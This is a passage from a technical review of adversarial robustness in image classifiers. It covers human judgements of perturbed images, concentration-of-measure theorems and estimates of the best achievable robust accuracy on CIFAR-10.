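$$\varepsilon^*(x) = \min\{\|\Delta\| : \mathcal{O}(x+\Delta) \notin \{y, \bot\}\}$$

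Here y is the original class, Δ is the change, 𝒪 is the label that people would give, and ⊥ means that the picture has no recognisable class. If a classifier keeps its answer for all changes up to a budget larger than ε*(x), it must be wrong about at least one picture. If the budget is smaller, larger changes that don't affect the class may still fool the classifier.

In one experiment, 40 people labeled digits that researchers had altered. An automated method limited to an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 changed the label people gave for 21% of the digits. On the digits whose label changed, an undefended network's output matched the new human label 33% of the time, while the output of a network adversarially trained for that budget never did.

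Training can produce such classifiers because datasets are less varied than the real world. In the digit dataset, for instance, the number of bright pixels helps to predict whether a picture is an 8, and small changes to each pixel hardly affect that number. A network can rely on this feature and score well, although the feature has little to do with what makes a digit an 8. Shifting and rotating the training digits made networks agree with people more often, but those trained with large perturbation budgets still agreed with people less often than an undefended network did.

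When an attack produces an invalid image, the CIFAR-10 benchmark still counts only the original label as correct. To score 100%, a network would have to give the original label even to images like the roughly 280 in the 2024 study for which most judges chose the same wrong class as the network tested.

### Why a fixed budget is a poor stand-in for "imperceptible"

A norm measures changes to pixel values without regard to what they depict. Moving a striped picture sideways by one pixel can change values along the edges from black to white, far more than 8/255, although a person would hardly notice. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) makes this point about slight shifts and rotations, and adds that a norm treats all pixels alike, although those along an object's edges matter more to people. The pineapple shows the opposite problem, since random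 noise of the same ℓ2 length leaves the goldfinch perfectly recognisable.

People can also notice changes within the standard budget. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) found that people were poor at spotting small perturbations but much better at spotting larger ones, and it argues that changes of 8/255 may be too easy to notice. A visible change does not necessarily make an image invalid, since people in the experiments by Veerabadran and colleagues could usually still name the object at 16/255. For a benchmark, whether the class has changed matters more than whether people can see the change.

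Replacing the norm with a better measure of distance is hard. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) compared several measures with people's judgements of small changes. None of the pixel norms matched those judgements, and neither did a standard index of structural similarity or a distance based on a neural network's internal features. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) had more success with LPIPS, a feature-based distance intended to match human judgements of similarity. Across seven types of attack, LPIPS correlated well with how easily people could spot the changes. This supports using LPIPS to measure how visible a change is, but a subtle change can still alter the image's class.

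Tramèr and colleagues prove that building a distance that always places pictures of the same class closer together than pictures of different classes is as hard as building a perfect classifier. This is because anyone with such a distance and one labelled example of each class could label any picture correctly by finding the nearest example.

### Scoring against what the altered image shows

Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing from the benchmark the images that AutoAttack can make invalid. This is simple, but an image that becomes invalid when AutoAttack targets one network may stay clear when it targets another. A fixed list based on the 2024 network would exclude some fair tests of later networks and leave in some unfair ones.

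In a more accurate benchmark, a panel of people would label the altered images for each network. The majority label would count as the correct answer, whether it was the original class or a new one, and images without a majority would be excluded. This would penalise both oversensitive and excessively invariant networks. It would also be expensive, because five judgements on each of 10,000 images come to 50,000 for every network tested, and a new attack would require new labels.

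The alternative, which Bartoldson and colleagues also recommend, is to restrict the attacker to changes that preserve the class. Each image would then have its own budget, below ε*(x). Estimating that budget requires a search for the smallest change that misleads people, and like any attack, the search might not find that change. An automatic judge would be cheaper than human judges, but in the 2024 test GPT-4 labelled 44% of the altered images correctly, compared with a human average of 64%.

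## Theorems that say small perturbations must succeed

Experiments can only test the networks and people available. In 2018, four groups of researchers each proved that, for certain kinds of data, small perturbations must succeed against classifiers of any design. Two of the proofs exempt a classifier that never makes a mistake. All four rely on concentration of measure, the geometric fact that in many high-dimensional spaces, almost every point lies close to any set that is not tiny.

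### Why most of a high-dimensional sphere is near its equator

The southern hemisphere covers 50% of a globe's surface. Adding a strip north of the equator whose width is 0.05 times the globe's radius (about 3 degrees of latitude) brings the total to only 52.5%.

A sphere in n dimensions is the set of all lists of n numbers whose squares add up to 1. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so we use n = 3,072. The squares of a point's coordinates then average 1/3072, and a typical coordinate is about 1/√3072, or 0.018, in size. One coordinate is the point's height above the equator, so almost every point is very close to the equator. In this sphere, the strip that added 2.5% to the globe covers nearly the whole northern hemisphere.

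Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, give the inequality in this form. The points within a distance ε of a hemisphere, measured along the surface, make up at least this share of the sphere:

$$1-\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{8}}\;e^{-(n-1)\,\epsilon^2/2}$$

With n = 3,072 and ε = 0.05, the share is at least 98.7%. With ε = 0.1, it includes all but about one point in 7 million. These distances are short, since two random points on this sphere are typically 1.41 apart.

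The same holds for sets of any shape. Under the isoperimetric inequality, a hemisphere grows the least when expanded, compared with all other sets covering half the sphere. So if a classifier divides the sphere into two equal classes, at least 97% of points are within 0.05 of the other class, however convoluted the boundary.

Much smaller sets also grow quickly. A cap that covers 1% of the sphere begins 0.042 above the equator. Expanding it by 0.042 makes it cover half the sphere, and expanding it by another 0.042 makes it cover 99%. If a classifier mislabels 1% of the sphere, nearly every point is within 0.084 of a mistake.

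### From a few errors to errors almost everywhere

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) applied this to a toy problem in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (originally titled *Adversarial Spheres*). Their data are random points on two concentric spheres, of radius 1 and 1.3, and the classifier must tell which sphere a point is on. An adversarial example is a nearby point on the same sphere that the classifier gets wrong. Staying on the same sphere keeps the true label unchanged, so every adversarial example is a real mistake.

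The argument starts from a classifier that mislabels a share μ of the inner sphere. Of all regions of that size, a cap is the farthest on average from the rest of the sphere, and in high dimensions even a small cap starts near the equator. The average distance from a random point to the nearest error can therefore be at most about

$$d \approx \frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where Φ⁻¹(1−μ) is the number of standard deviations that a normally distributed quantity exceeds with probability μ. In the 500 dimensions that Gilmer and colleagues used, an error rate of 1% allows an average distance of at most 0.104. Doubling that distance requires an error rate of about 1.7 in a million, a 6,000-fold improvement.

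A small network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million more. Yet an attack starting from random points on the inner sphere found errors an average of 0.18 away. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

This theorem does not rule out a perfectly robust classifier, because a perfect classifier has no errors for a point to be near. It is easy to write one by hand that compares a point's distance from the centre with 1.15. Gilmer and colleagues also trained a network whose structure suited the problem, and with unlimited data it learned a perfect rule. With a million examples, it made no mistakes on 20 million random points but still had adversarial examples. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another method that gives a nearly perfect robust classifier for the two spheres from a modest amount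 of data. The difficulty in this problem is therefore in learning a robust classifier from data.

Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, extended the argument to any distribution with strong enough concentration. They measure concentration with a function α(b), the largest share of the data that can lie farther than b from a set containing at least half of it. An adversarial example is again a real mistake, meaning a nearby point whose own true label differs from the classifier's answer. The proof has three steps:

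1. The classifier is wrong on a share μ of the data, and the attacker has a budget b₁ for which α(b₁) is less than μ.
2. Suppose at least half the data were farther than b₁ from every error. Expanding that half by b₁ would cover more than 1 − μ of the data, so it would have to include an error. That is a contradiction, so more than half the data must be within b₁ of an error.
3. Expanding this majority by a further distance b₂ leaves out at most a share α(b₂).

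In many high-dimensional spaces, α(b) is at most k₁e^(−k₂nb²) for some constants k₁ and k₂. The attacker can then reach all but a share γ of the data with any budget above

$$b = \frac{\sqrt{\ln(k_1/\mu)}+\sqrt{\ln(k_1/\gamma)}}{\sqrt{k_2\,n}}$$

The published theorem has both logarithms under a single root, but its proof requires the sum of two roots. On the sphere in 3,072 dimensions, an error rate of 1% makes 99% of points vulnerable at a budget of 0.104. That is slightly more than the 0.084 obtained from the cap, because the general method is less exact. Cutting the error rate to one in a million raises the budget only to 0.145, so accuracy gives a classifier little protection unless it is almost perfect.

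The theorem covers bell-shaped (Gaussian) data, data spread evenly through a cube, and any data whose coordinates are independent of one another. For independent coordinates, Mahloujifar and colleagues measure a perturbation by the number of coordinates changed. If each input has 3,072 independent values and the classifier's error rate is 1%, an attacker who can change 169 of those values to anything can cause a mistake on at least 99% of inputs. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are far from independent, and the researchers left the study of images to future work.

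### Limits that apply to perfect classifiers too

The theorem in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) applies even to a classifier that makes no initial errors. It assumes that a smooth generator produces the images from d random numbers, each drawn from a normal distribution. Smoothness means that a small change in these numbers changes the image only slightly. An adversarial example here is any nearby image on which the classifier's prediction changes, whether or not the new prediction is wrong.

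By sorting pictures into classes, the classifier also sorts the hidden numbers that produce them. If no class takes up more than half of the hidden space, a Gaussian version of the isoperimetric inequality puts most points a short step from another class. Smoothness then makes that short step a small change to the picture. If the picture changes by at most L times the length of the hidden step, the share of pictures whose prediction changes within a distance η is at least

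$$1-\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}}\;e^{-\eta^2/(2L^2)}$$

A distance of 2L is therefore enough for 83% of pictures. If L = 1 and a typical picture has a length of about √d, this distance is about 20% of the picture's length when d is 100 and 2% when d is 10,000.

Fawzi and colleagues also estimated the limit for CIFAR-10, using a generator that makes each picture from a vector of 100 hidden numbers. The vector's length is typically about 10, but with ten equally common classes, moving it by 0.16 is enough to change the prediction for a quarter of the pictures. From the generator's measured smoothness, they estimated that this move changes the picture by at most 10% of its length. For a uniform mid-grey thumbnail, whose ℓ2 length is 27.7, 10% is about 2.8, over five times the standard ℓ2 budget of 0.5. An adversarially trained network was much weaker than the theorem requires, since its prediction changed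 on a quarter of the pictures at only 0.2% of their length.

The new prediction may be correct, because a short step in the hidden space might turn a cat into a dog. The theorem also applies to human observers. Fawzi and colleagues point out that if people do resist small perturbations, the smooth generator with very many hidden numbers that the theorem assumes cannot be an accurate model of natural images.

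Shafahi and colleagues assume less about how the images arise. Each image has n values between 0 and 1, so it is a point in an n-dimensional cube. The images of a class c can be distributed over the cube in any way, as long as their density never exceeds U_c. A class spread evenly over the cube has a density of 1. As in the benchmark, an adversarial example is a nearby image that the classifier labels as anything other than c.

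The theorem applies to every class to which the classifier gives no more than half the cube. The other labels then fill at least half, and concentration puts nearly the whole cube within a short distance of them. Only a small volume is left for images of class c that are safe from attack. Since the density of the class is at most U_c, the share of its images in that volume is at most U_c times the volume. For an ℓ2 budget of ε, the share of the class that is either misclassified or vulnerable is at least

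$$1-U_c\,\frac{e^{-\pi\epsilon^2}}{2\pi\epsilon}$$

Because of a misprint, some formulas in the published paper have 2π in the exponent, which makes the bound look much stronger than it is.

| Theorem | Assumption about the data | What counts as an adversarial example | Applies to a perfect classifier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gilmer and colleagues | Random points on two spheres | A wrong label for the altered point | No |
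| Mahloujifar and colleagues | Any strongly concentrated distribution | A wrong label for the altered point | No |
| Fawzi and colleagues | A smooth generator with Gaussian inputs | A changed prediction | Yes |
| Shafahi and colleagues | Classes of limited density in a cube | Any label except the original class | Yes |

### The cube theorem at a budget of 1.74

Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 produces a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of 8/255 × √3072, or 1.74. At that length, the fraction in the formula is about 7 × 10⁻⁶, so at most about 7 millionths of the cube is safe for any class the theorem covers.

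Suppose that ten classes each fill their own tenth of the cube evenly. A classifier that knows the boundaries has a clean accuracy of 100%. Each class has a density of 10, so fewer than one image in 10,000 can be safe in any class to which a classifier assigns no more than half the cube. At least nine of the ten classes meet that condition. Robust accuracy therefore cannot exceed about 10% for any classifier, which is an existence limit in the full sense. A classifier could reach 10% by giving the same answer to every image.

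The bound becomes useless when U_c exceeds about 150,000, because the share it guarantees to be vulnerable is then negative. In 3,072 dimensions, a class can reach that density while being spread almost evenly over the cube. For example, if the range of each value is divided into 256 equal levels, a class could be spread evenly over all the images that never use the top level. These images fill (255/256)^3072 of the cube, or about one part in 167,000, so the density is about 167,000 and the bound gives no information. A tighter version of the inequality, for a class that gets only a tenth of the cube, still gives a useful bound with one level missing but not with two.

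The maximum density is a crude measure of how the data are arranged, so images can be vulnerable even when the bound is uninformative. For example, if all ten classes avoided the top level, the theorem would apply to the slightly smaller cube that they fill, and nearly every image would be vulnerable again.

The choice of norm matters just as much, because an ℓ2 attacker can spend most of the budget on a few values and an ℓ∞ attacker cannot. The tighter inequality gives the following minimum shares of vulnerable images when the classes fill the cube evenly and the classifier gives each an equal part:

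| Attacker's budget | Two classes | Ten classes |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 6.3% | 13% |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | 79% | 94% |
| ℓ2, 1.74 | 99.999% | over 99.9999% |

The low ℓ∞ figures are not due to a weak proof. Suppose the class depends only on whether one particular value in the image is above or below 0.5. An ℓ∞ attacker can change the answer only if that value is already within 8/255 of 0.5, which is true of 6.3% of images, while an ℓ2 attacker with a budget of 1.74 can move the value across its entire range. So even for perfectly uniform data, the theorem is far from ruling out high robust accuracy under the attack that CIFAR-10 researchers normally use.

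### Budgets compared with distances between images

Two random points in the 3,072-dimensional cube are typically 22.6 apart. The standard ℓ2 budget of 0.5 is about 2% of that distance, and 1.74 is about 8%. On the sphere, distances of 0.05 to 0.1 reach nearly every point, and these are 4% to 7% of the typical distance between points. So where the theorems' premises hold, the perturbations they require are about the same relative size as those used in practice.

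Photographs are usually closer together than random points in the cube. If the values in two thumbnails typically differ by 50 levels out of 255, the thumbnails are 10.9 apart, and a change of 1.74 covers about 16% of that distance. Robust accuracy depends on how many images have a differently labelled neighbour close by and on whether a classifier can put its boundary between them, so the average distance doesn't determine it.

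### Whether more pixels make images easier to attack

Shafahi and colleagues proved that large images are not necessarily easier to attack than small ones, even though concentration gets stronger as the number of dimensions grows. They considered enlarging each image in MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, by replacing every pixel with a block of b by b identical pixels. Each image then has b² times as many dimensions, but its ℓ2 length and the ℓ2 change needed to defeat every possible classifier both grow by a factor of b, so the change needed stays the same relative to the image.

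The proof converts a classifier for one image size into a classifier for the other by copying pixels to enlarge an image or averaging blocks of pixels to shrink it. In the cube theorem, the density of the enlarged images rises just fast enough to cancel the effect of the extra dimensions.

In experiments, ordinary networks were much easier to fool on enlarged digits. For adversarially trained networks, the change needed to fool them doubled with each doubling of the image's width, as the theorem predicts. The ordinary networks' extra fragility therefore came from their training.

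Shafahi and colleagues also compared CIFAR-10 with digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels, which have almost the same number of values per image. Networks were far more vulnerable on CIFAR-10, and the researchers suggested that more complex images have a lower fundamental limit on robustness. That may be true, but networks from 2018 were a poor guide to the limit, because robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has since risen by about 30 points with the same images and ℓ∞ budget.

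Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, tested resolution on more realistic images. They shrank large pictures to widths of 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels, so that the content stayed the same. The pictures showed vegetable seeds, food, or scenes made by ten AI image generators, which the classifier had to tell apart. The researchers trained 192 networks, using four architectures and three kinds of defence as well as ordinary training. They then measured the smallest change that fooled each network on 90% of the images it had first labelled correctly. For the most robust network at each size, their results imply these figures:

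| Images | Typical change per value, 64 pixels wide | Typical change per value, 400 pixels wide | ℓ2 length, 64 pixels wide | ℓ2 length, 400 pixels wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetable seeds | 6.6 levels | 1.7 levels | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food | 4.5 levels | 1.9 levels | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| AI-generated scenes | 2.1 levels | 0.5 levels | 0.9 | 1.3 |

In all three datasets, fooling the networks took a smaller change per value when the pictures were larger. The total ℓ2 length of the change rose only 1.3 to 2.6 times, while the length of a typical picture rose about sixfold because the number of values rose 39-fold. The networks therefore became easier to fool relative to the size of the picture.

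Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is geometry, the images or the networks. But the averaging argument rules out a fundamental limit that gets worse with resolution. A classifier for 256-pixel pictures can average each block of 4 by 4 pixels and pass the result to a robust 64-pixel network. Averaging can't increase the typical change per value, so the combination withstands at least as large a change as the small network. On the food pictures, that would be about 4.5 levels, compared with 2.4 for the best network trained directly at 256 pixels, so high-resolution networks evidently fall short of what is possible. The combination would lose some clean accuracy, because small pictures lose detail, and the small network might need retraining, because the researchers shrank their pictures differently.

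The same paper extends the cube theorem to attackers who want a particular wrong answer. If the classifier assigns every class at least a tenth of the cube, aiming for a chosen class adds at most about 0.86 to the ℓ2 length of the change needed, in any number of dimensions. In the experiments, targeted changes were on average about 1.5 to 2 times as long as untargeted ones. The extended theorem still requires classes of limited density, so it has the same difficulty with real images as the original.

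### What the theorems leave open for photographs

Photographs seem to be packed far too densely for the cube theorem to apply. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated the volume of each class by fitting a box around its images, aligned with the directions in which they vary most. At 32 by 32 pixels, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, the largest box, for pizza, filled only about 10⁻⁸⁸⁰ of the cube. At that volume, the bound is uninformative for any ℓ2 budget below about 25, and a budget of 27.7 is enough to turn any picture into a plain grey square.

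The estimate is rough because the food dataset has only 500 original pictures per class. The researchers added flipped, cropped and otherwise altered copies, so the boxes may be much too small. But the estimate would have to be wrong by hundreds of orders of magnitude for the cube theorem to be informative at ordinary budgets.

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) proved in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class has nearly all its images packed into a volume that shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions. They give an example on the sphere in which one class forms a dense cluster around a single point and the other fills the rest of the surface evenly. In this example, the sphere version of Shafahi and colleagues' theorem is uninformative, and a simple dividing line is robust. Concentration even helps the classifier, because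 almost every point of the second class lies near the equator, far from the cluster.

However, packing the data into small regions is not enough to guarantee a robust classifier. Two classes could share the same region, or form thin layers so close together that an attacker could easily move an image from one to the other. Pal and colleagues therefore also had to assume that the dense regions of different classes are mostly well separated.

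Later work has not closed this gap. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) applies the same geometry to convolutional networks with random weights, so its result doesn't set a limit for classifiers in general. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, concludes that the sphere bound by itself probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples.

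The cube theorem and the generator theorem prove limits on robustness for the distributions they describe, and no improvement in training could overcome those limits. Neither theorem settles whether photographs have such a limit, because that depends on how close photographs of different classes come to one another, which none of the proofs establishes.

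## Estimates of the best possible classifier on real images

If two differently labelled photographs are within twice the perturbation budget of each other, an attacker can turn both into the same picture, so no classifier can be robust on both. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, looked for such pairs in four datasets and found none in CIFAR-10. Other researchers have tried to estimate the best possible robust accuracy for the population of images from which CIFAR-10 is drawn. Their estimates range from 67% to 94%, and oddly the lowest is for the smallest budget.

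### Distances between images of different classes

Yang and colleagues measured distances in the ℓ∞ norm. In pixel levels out of 255, their results are:

| Dataset | Budget | Twice the budget | Closest training images with different labels | Closest test and training images with different labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 25.5 | 51 | 188 | 207 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 16 | 54 | 56 |
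| SVHN (house numbers) | 8 | 16 | 24 | 28 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 1.3 | 2.6 | 46 | 57 |

In the last two datasets, they set aside a handful of duplicates and very noisy images.

With gaps this wide, a lookup table of the CIFAR-10 training images is perfectly robust on those images. For any picture x, it finds the distance to the nearest stored image of each class and chooses the class with the smallest distance:

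$$g(x) = \arg\min_i \; \min_{z \in X_i} \|x - z\|_\infty$$

Here X_i is the set of stored images of class i. A stored cat image is at distance 0 from the cat set and at least 54 levels from every other class. An attacker with a budget of 8 levels can raise the distance to the cat set to at most 8 and cannot bring the distance to any other class below 46, so the classifier still outputs "cat". The same argument works for any budget below 27 levels, which is more than three times the standard 8.

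Yang and colleagues prove a general version. If every possible image of one class is at least 2r from every possible image of any other, then the same rule, with X_i now containing every possible image of class i, has 100% robust accuracy at a budget of r. They also built proof-of-concept neural networks that are highly accurate and robust on some of these datasets, so such a classifier doesn't have to be a lookup table.

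### Why a well-separated sample is weak evidence

The lookup table loses its guarantee on unseen pictures. A new picture of a cat is at distance a from the nearest stored cat and distance b from the nearest stored image of another class. The answer is safe only if a + 8 is less than b − 8. If b is 56, a has to be below 40, but two different photographs of cats seldom agree to within 40 levels in all 3,072 values.

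Storing more images would eventually solve this. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, prove that if a perfectly robust classifier exists at an ℓ∞ budget of δ, a nearest-neighbour classifier reaches an average robust accuracy of at least 99% at half that budget once it has

$$n \ge 37\left\lceil \frac{1}{\delta} \right\rceil^{d}$$

random training images, where d is the number of values in each image. To get a final budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, δ has to be 16/255, and the formula gives about 10^3700 images. Fewer might be enough, but the guarantee is clearly of no practical use.

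A more basic problem is that a sample can look well separated when the classes are not. Suppose again that ten classes each fill their own tenth of the 3,072-dimensional cube evenly. The cube theorem caps robust accuracy for these data at about 10% when the ℓ2 budget is 1.74. Yet in a random sample of 60,000 such images, even the closest two would be about 21 apart, six times as far as twice the budget (about 3.5). Anyone who measured only the sample would conclude that a perfectly robust classifier exists. In high dimensions, nearly every image can have a differently labelled neighbour close by, even though no sample of practical size will include one.

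This example shows that a gap of 54 levels between sampled images is weak evidence about the gap between whole classes. It doesn't show that the cat and dog classes overlap, because photographs are very different from uniform noise. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements imply perfect robustness on the distribution only if one assumes that the sampled images represent the full range of each class.

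### How tightly the images must be packed

Instead of measuring images, Pal and colleagues asked what any distribution must look like if a robust classifier exists. Their requirement that the images occupy a small volume follows from a short geometric argument. Scale the images so that they all lie inside a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions, and let A be the region that the classifier labels "cat". A cat is safe from an ℓ2 attacker with budget ε only if everything within ε of it is also in A. The safe cats therefore lie in a smaller region S, which is what remains of A after its edges move inwards by ε. The Brunn–Minkowski inequality, a standard result about the volumes of expanded shapes, then gives

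$$\mathrm{vol}(S) \le (1-\epsilon)^n\,\mathrm{vol}(A) \le e^{-n\epsilon}\,\mathrm{vol}(A)$$

With 3,072 dimensions and a perturbation budget of 1% of the radius, S has less than 10⁻¹³ of the volume of A, and nearly all the cat images must be inside S.

This requirement is easy to meet in 3,072 dimensions. A ball with 99% of the radius of another has only about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ of its volume, so a class can meet the requirement just by staying slightly away from the edge of its region. Many distributions that look nothing like photographs would also meet it.

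The condition that guarantees a robust classifier is stricter. Suppose each class has a core region that contains all but a share δ of its images, and at most a share γ of each class's images lie within 2ε of another class's core. Pal and colleagues prove that some classifier then has a robust error of at most δ + γ. This classifier assigns every point within ε of a core to that core's class, except where these expanded cores overlap. If 1% of images lie outside their class's core and 2% lie within 2ε of another class's core, the best robust accuracy is at least 97%.

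This theorem is more useful than the separation theorem because it tolerates exceptions. A single photograph that appears twice with different labels violates the separation condition but adds almost nothing to γ. Applying the theorem to CIFAR-10, however, would require finding the cores and measuring both shares on new images. Pal and colleagues suggest that photographs are concentrated, on the grounds that people and some certified classifiers recognise them robustly. That reasoning assumes robust classification is possible, so it can't be evidence for it.

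### Searching for the set with the smallest neighbourhood

Concentration of measure can defeat a classifier that makes a few mistakes by putting most images close to one of them. Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, tested whether this happens with real images. They wanted to estimate

$$h(\alpha,\epsilon) = \inf\{\,\mu(E_\epsilon) : \mu(E) \ge \alpha\,\}$$

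where E is any set of pictures, μ(E) is the share of images that fall in it, and E_ε contains every picture within ε of E. If E is the set of pictures that a classifier gets wrong, then μ(E_ε) is its adversarial risk, the share of images from which an attacker can reach a mistake. No classifier with an error rate of α or more can have an adversarial risk below h.

Nobody can try every possible set, so the researchers searched only among sets with a simple shape. For ℓ∞ attacks they proceeded as follows:

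1. Sort the training images by the distance to their 50th nearest neighbour, so that images in crowded regions come first.
2. Group the most crowded images into clusters and draw a box around each cluster.
3. Treat everything outside the boxes as the set of mistakes, and adjust the number of clustered images until the mistakes make up about 5% of the data.
4. Shrink each box by the budget on every side, and count the test images that are now outside.

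The errors need to be far from dense clusters of images, because an error inside a cluster would make all the images near it vulnerable. With 40 boxes and a perturbation budget of 8/255, the error set contained 5.9% of CIFAR-10 test images and its neighbourhood contained 18.1%.

*Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (Prescott, Zhang and Evans, 2021) replaced the boxes with a half-space, which has a single flat boundary. The set of mistakes is all the pictures x for which a weighted sum of pixel values, w·x + b, is zero or less. An attacker who can change each pixel value by up to ε can change the sum by at most ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, so expanding the set only shifts its boundary.

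For example, the mistakes might be the darkest 5% of pictures. If average brightness follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 32 levels, an attacker with a budget of 8 levels can darken about another 3% of pictures enough to join that group. Prescott and colleagues looked for something better than brightness, starting from the directions in which the images vary most, because an attacker needs a larger change to cross a boundary when the images are widely spread relative to the weights.

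The table gives the share of CIFAR-10 test images in the set of mistakes, followed by the share in its neighbourhood:

| ℓ∞ budget | Boxes (2019) | Half-spaces (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 5.7% → 8.1% | 5.1% → 5.3% |
| 4/255 | 6.1% → 13.7% | 5.2% → 5.7% |
| 8/255 | 5.9% → 18.1% | 5.2% → 6.3% |
| 16/255 | 5.3% → 28.8% | 5.2% → 7.3% |

At the standard budget, the estimate of unavoidable adversarial risk fell from 18.1% to 6.3%. Both teams used the same images, so the whole drop comes from the better search. Any set that a search finds gives an upper estimate of the unavoidable risk, because a set with an even smaller neighbourhood may exist. The first search, which used boxes, was also far off on artificial Gaussian data in 784 dimensions. It gave 89.8% where the exact answer is 25.95%, while the later search, which used half-spaces, gave 26.4%.

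The weak search had also made a well-known robust network for handwritten digits look closer to the limit than it was. Mahloujifar and colleagues estimated the unavoidable risk at 8.3% and concluded that the network, which attacks fooled on 10.7% of digits, was close to the limit. In nearly the same setting, Prescott and colleagues later found a set whose neighbourhood contained only 1.75% of the digits, a much lower estimate of the unavoidable risk.

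Results from half-spaces extend to unseen images better than distances between pairs do. Once the search has fixed a half-space, a simple calculation shows whether an image's distance from it is within the budget. The 6.3% figure comes from applying this calculation to a separate half of the dataset, so it doesn't depend on which images happen to have a close neighbour in the sample.

The results for ℓ2 attacks are similar. Mahloujifar and colleagues built sets of mistakes from balls around training images. At a budget of about 0.49, the best set grew only from 5.1% to 5.8% of test images. If the classes filled the cube evenly, almost every image would be vulnerable at that budget.

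### What an adversarial risk of 6.3% means

The 6.3% estimate for CIFAR-10 implies that concentration allows a classifier with about 5% clean error to be at least 93.7% robust, so concentration can't explain why today's networks fail on a quarter of the images. The 93.7% is not a ceiling, because 5.2 of the 6.3 points come from the choice to study classifiers with about 5% clean error, and the attacker adds only about one point. The best ordinary networks now mislabel 0.5% of clean images, and nothing in the method prevents a robust classifier from doing the same.

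The estimate also concerns whether a classifier exists, not whether it can be learned. The classifier it describes mislabels every picture in the chosen half-space and labels all others correctly. Building it requires a perfect labeller, which is what training is supposed to produce. Prescott and colleagues note that such a classifier may or may not be learnable, and Mahloujifar and colleagues say that finding one might be infeasible.

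Both studies score an answer against the true label of the altered picture, while the benchmark uses the original label. The 93.7% therefore doesn't include the label limit, and it is compatible with a benchmark score that levels off at 90% because of invalid images.

### Restricting mistakes to ambiguous images

The searches so far ignore labels, so reassigning every label at random would leave the result unchanged, even though it would make the classification problem hopeless. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (Zhang and Evans, 2021) illustrates this problem with two bell-shaped clusters of points, one for each class. The set with the smallest neighbourhood is at the far end of one cluster, where all the points clearly belong to one class. A real classifier would get those points right and make its mistakes between the clusters.

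They therefore searched only among sets of mistakes that contain enough ambiguous images. CIFAR-10H, a set of human judgements of the CIFAR-10 test images, records how many people chose each class. Zhang and Evans define the label uncertainty of an image as

$$u(x) = 1 - p_{\text{label}} + p_{\text{rival}}$$

where the first p is the share of people who chose the official label and the second is the share who chose the most popular alternative. If everyone agrees with the label, u is 0. If 70% say "cat" and 30% say "dog" for an image labelled "cat", it is 0.6. An even split gives 1, and unanimous agreement on a different class gives 2.

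More than 80% of test images score below 0.1. The images that the leading RobustBench networks misclassified averaged between 0.17 and 0.23, so Zhang and Evans required an average of at least 0.17. This requirement lowered the estimate of the best possible robust accuracy from about 90% to about 82% for a classifier with 8% clean error at a budget of 8/255. The 90% figure is unrelated to the forecast plateau. For a classifier with 5% clean error, the estimate fell only from 92.4% to 91.0%, and repeated runs of the search varied by about one percentage point.

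Zhang and Evans's constraint is sensible, but the 82% is not a firm ceiling. They describe it as the most one can hope for at that level of clean error, which would be true only if their search had found the best set. They used a step-by-step heuristic on half of the 10,000 test images, and a better search could raise the figure, just as using half-spaces raised the earlier estimate. The limit also applies only to classifiers with 8% clean error on images of this kind, and the most robust vision transformer already has a clean error of 4.2%.

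Ambiguity in the original photographs accounts for few of the failures. Zhang and Evans let an older network with 59.5% robust accuracy skip the most ambiguous 2% of test images, and its robust accuracy on the rest rose to 60.4%. By these figures, the network had failed on about 170 of the 200 skipped images, a much higher rate than average, but these were a small share of its roughly 4,050 failures.

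### Pairing images across classes

Even the best possible classifier may have some unavoidable error, because an attacker can sometimes change images from two different classes into the same image. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) calculates this error for two classes. It uses optimal transport, which here means pairing the images of one class with those of the other so that the total penalty is as small as possible. A pair, such as a cat and a dog, has a penalty of 0 if the two images are within twice the attacker's budget of each other, and 1 otherwise.

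Suppose the classes are equally common and the optimal transport plan matches a share m of the cats with dogs at zero cost. Under attack, a classifier must get at least one image in each pair wrong, so its robust error is at least m/2. If 10% of cats have such a partner, robust accuracy cannot exceed 95%. Bhagoji and colleagues show that the transport cost exactly determines the lowest possible error when any classifier is allowed. They also prove that a linear classifier achieves this minimum for classes with bell-shaped distributions.

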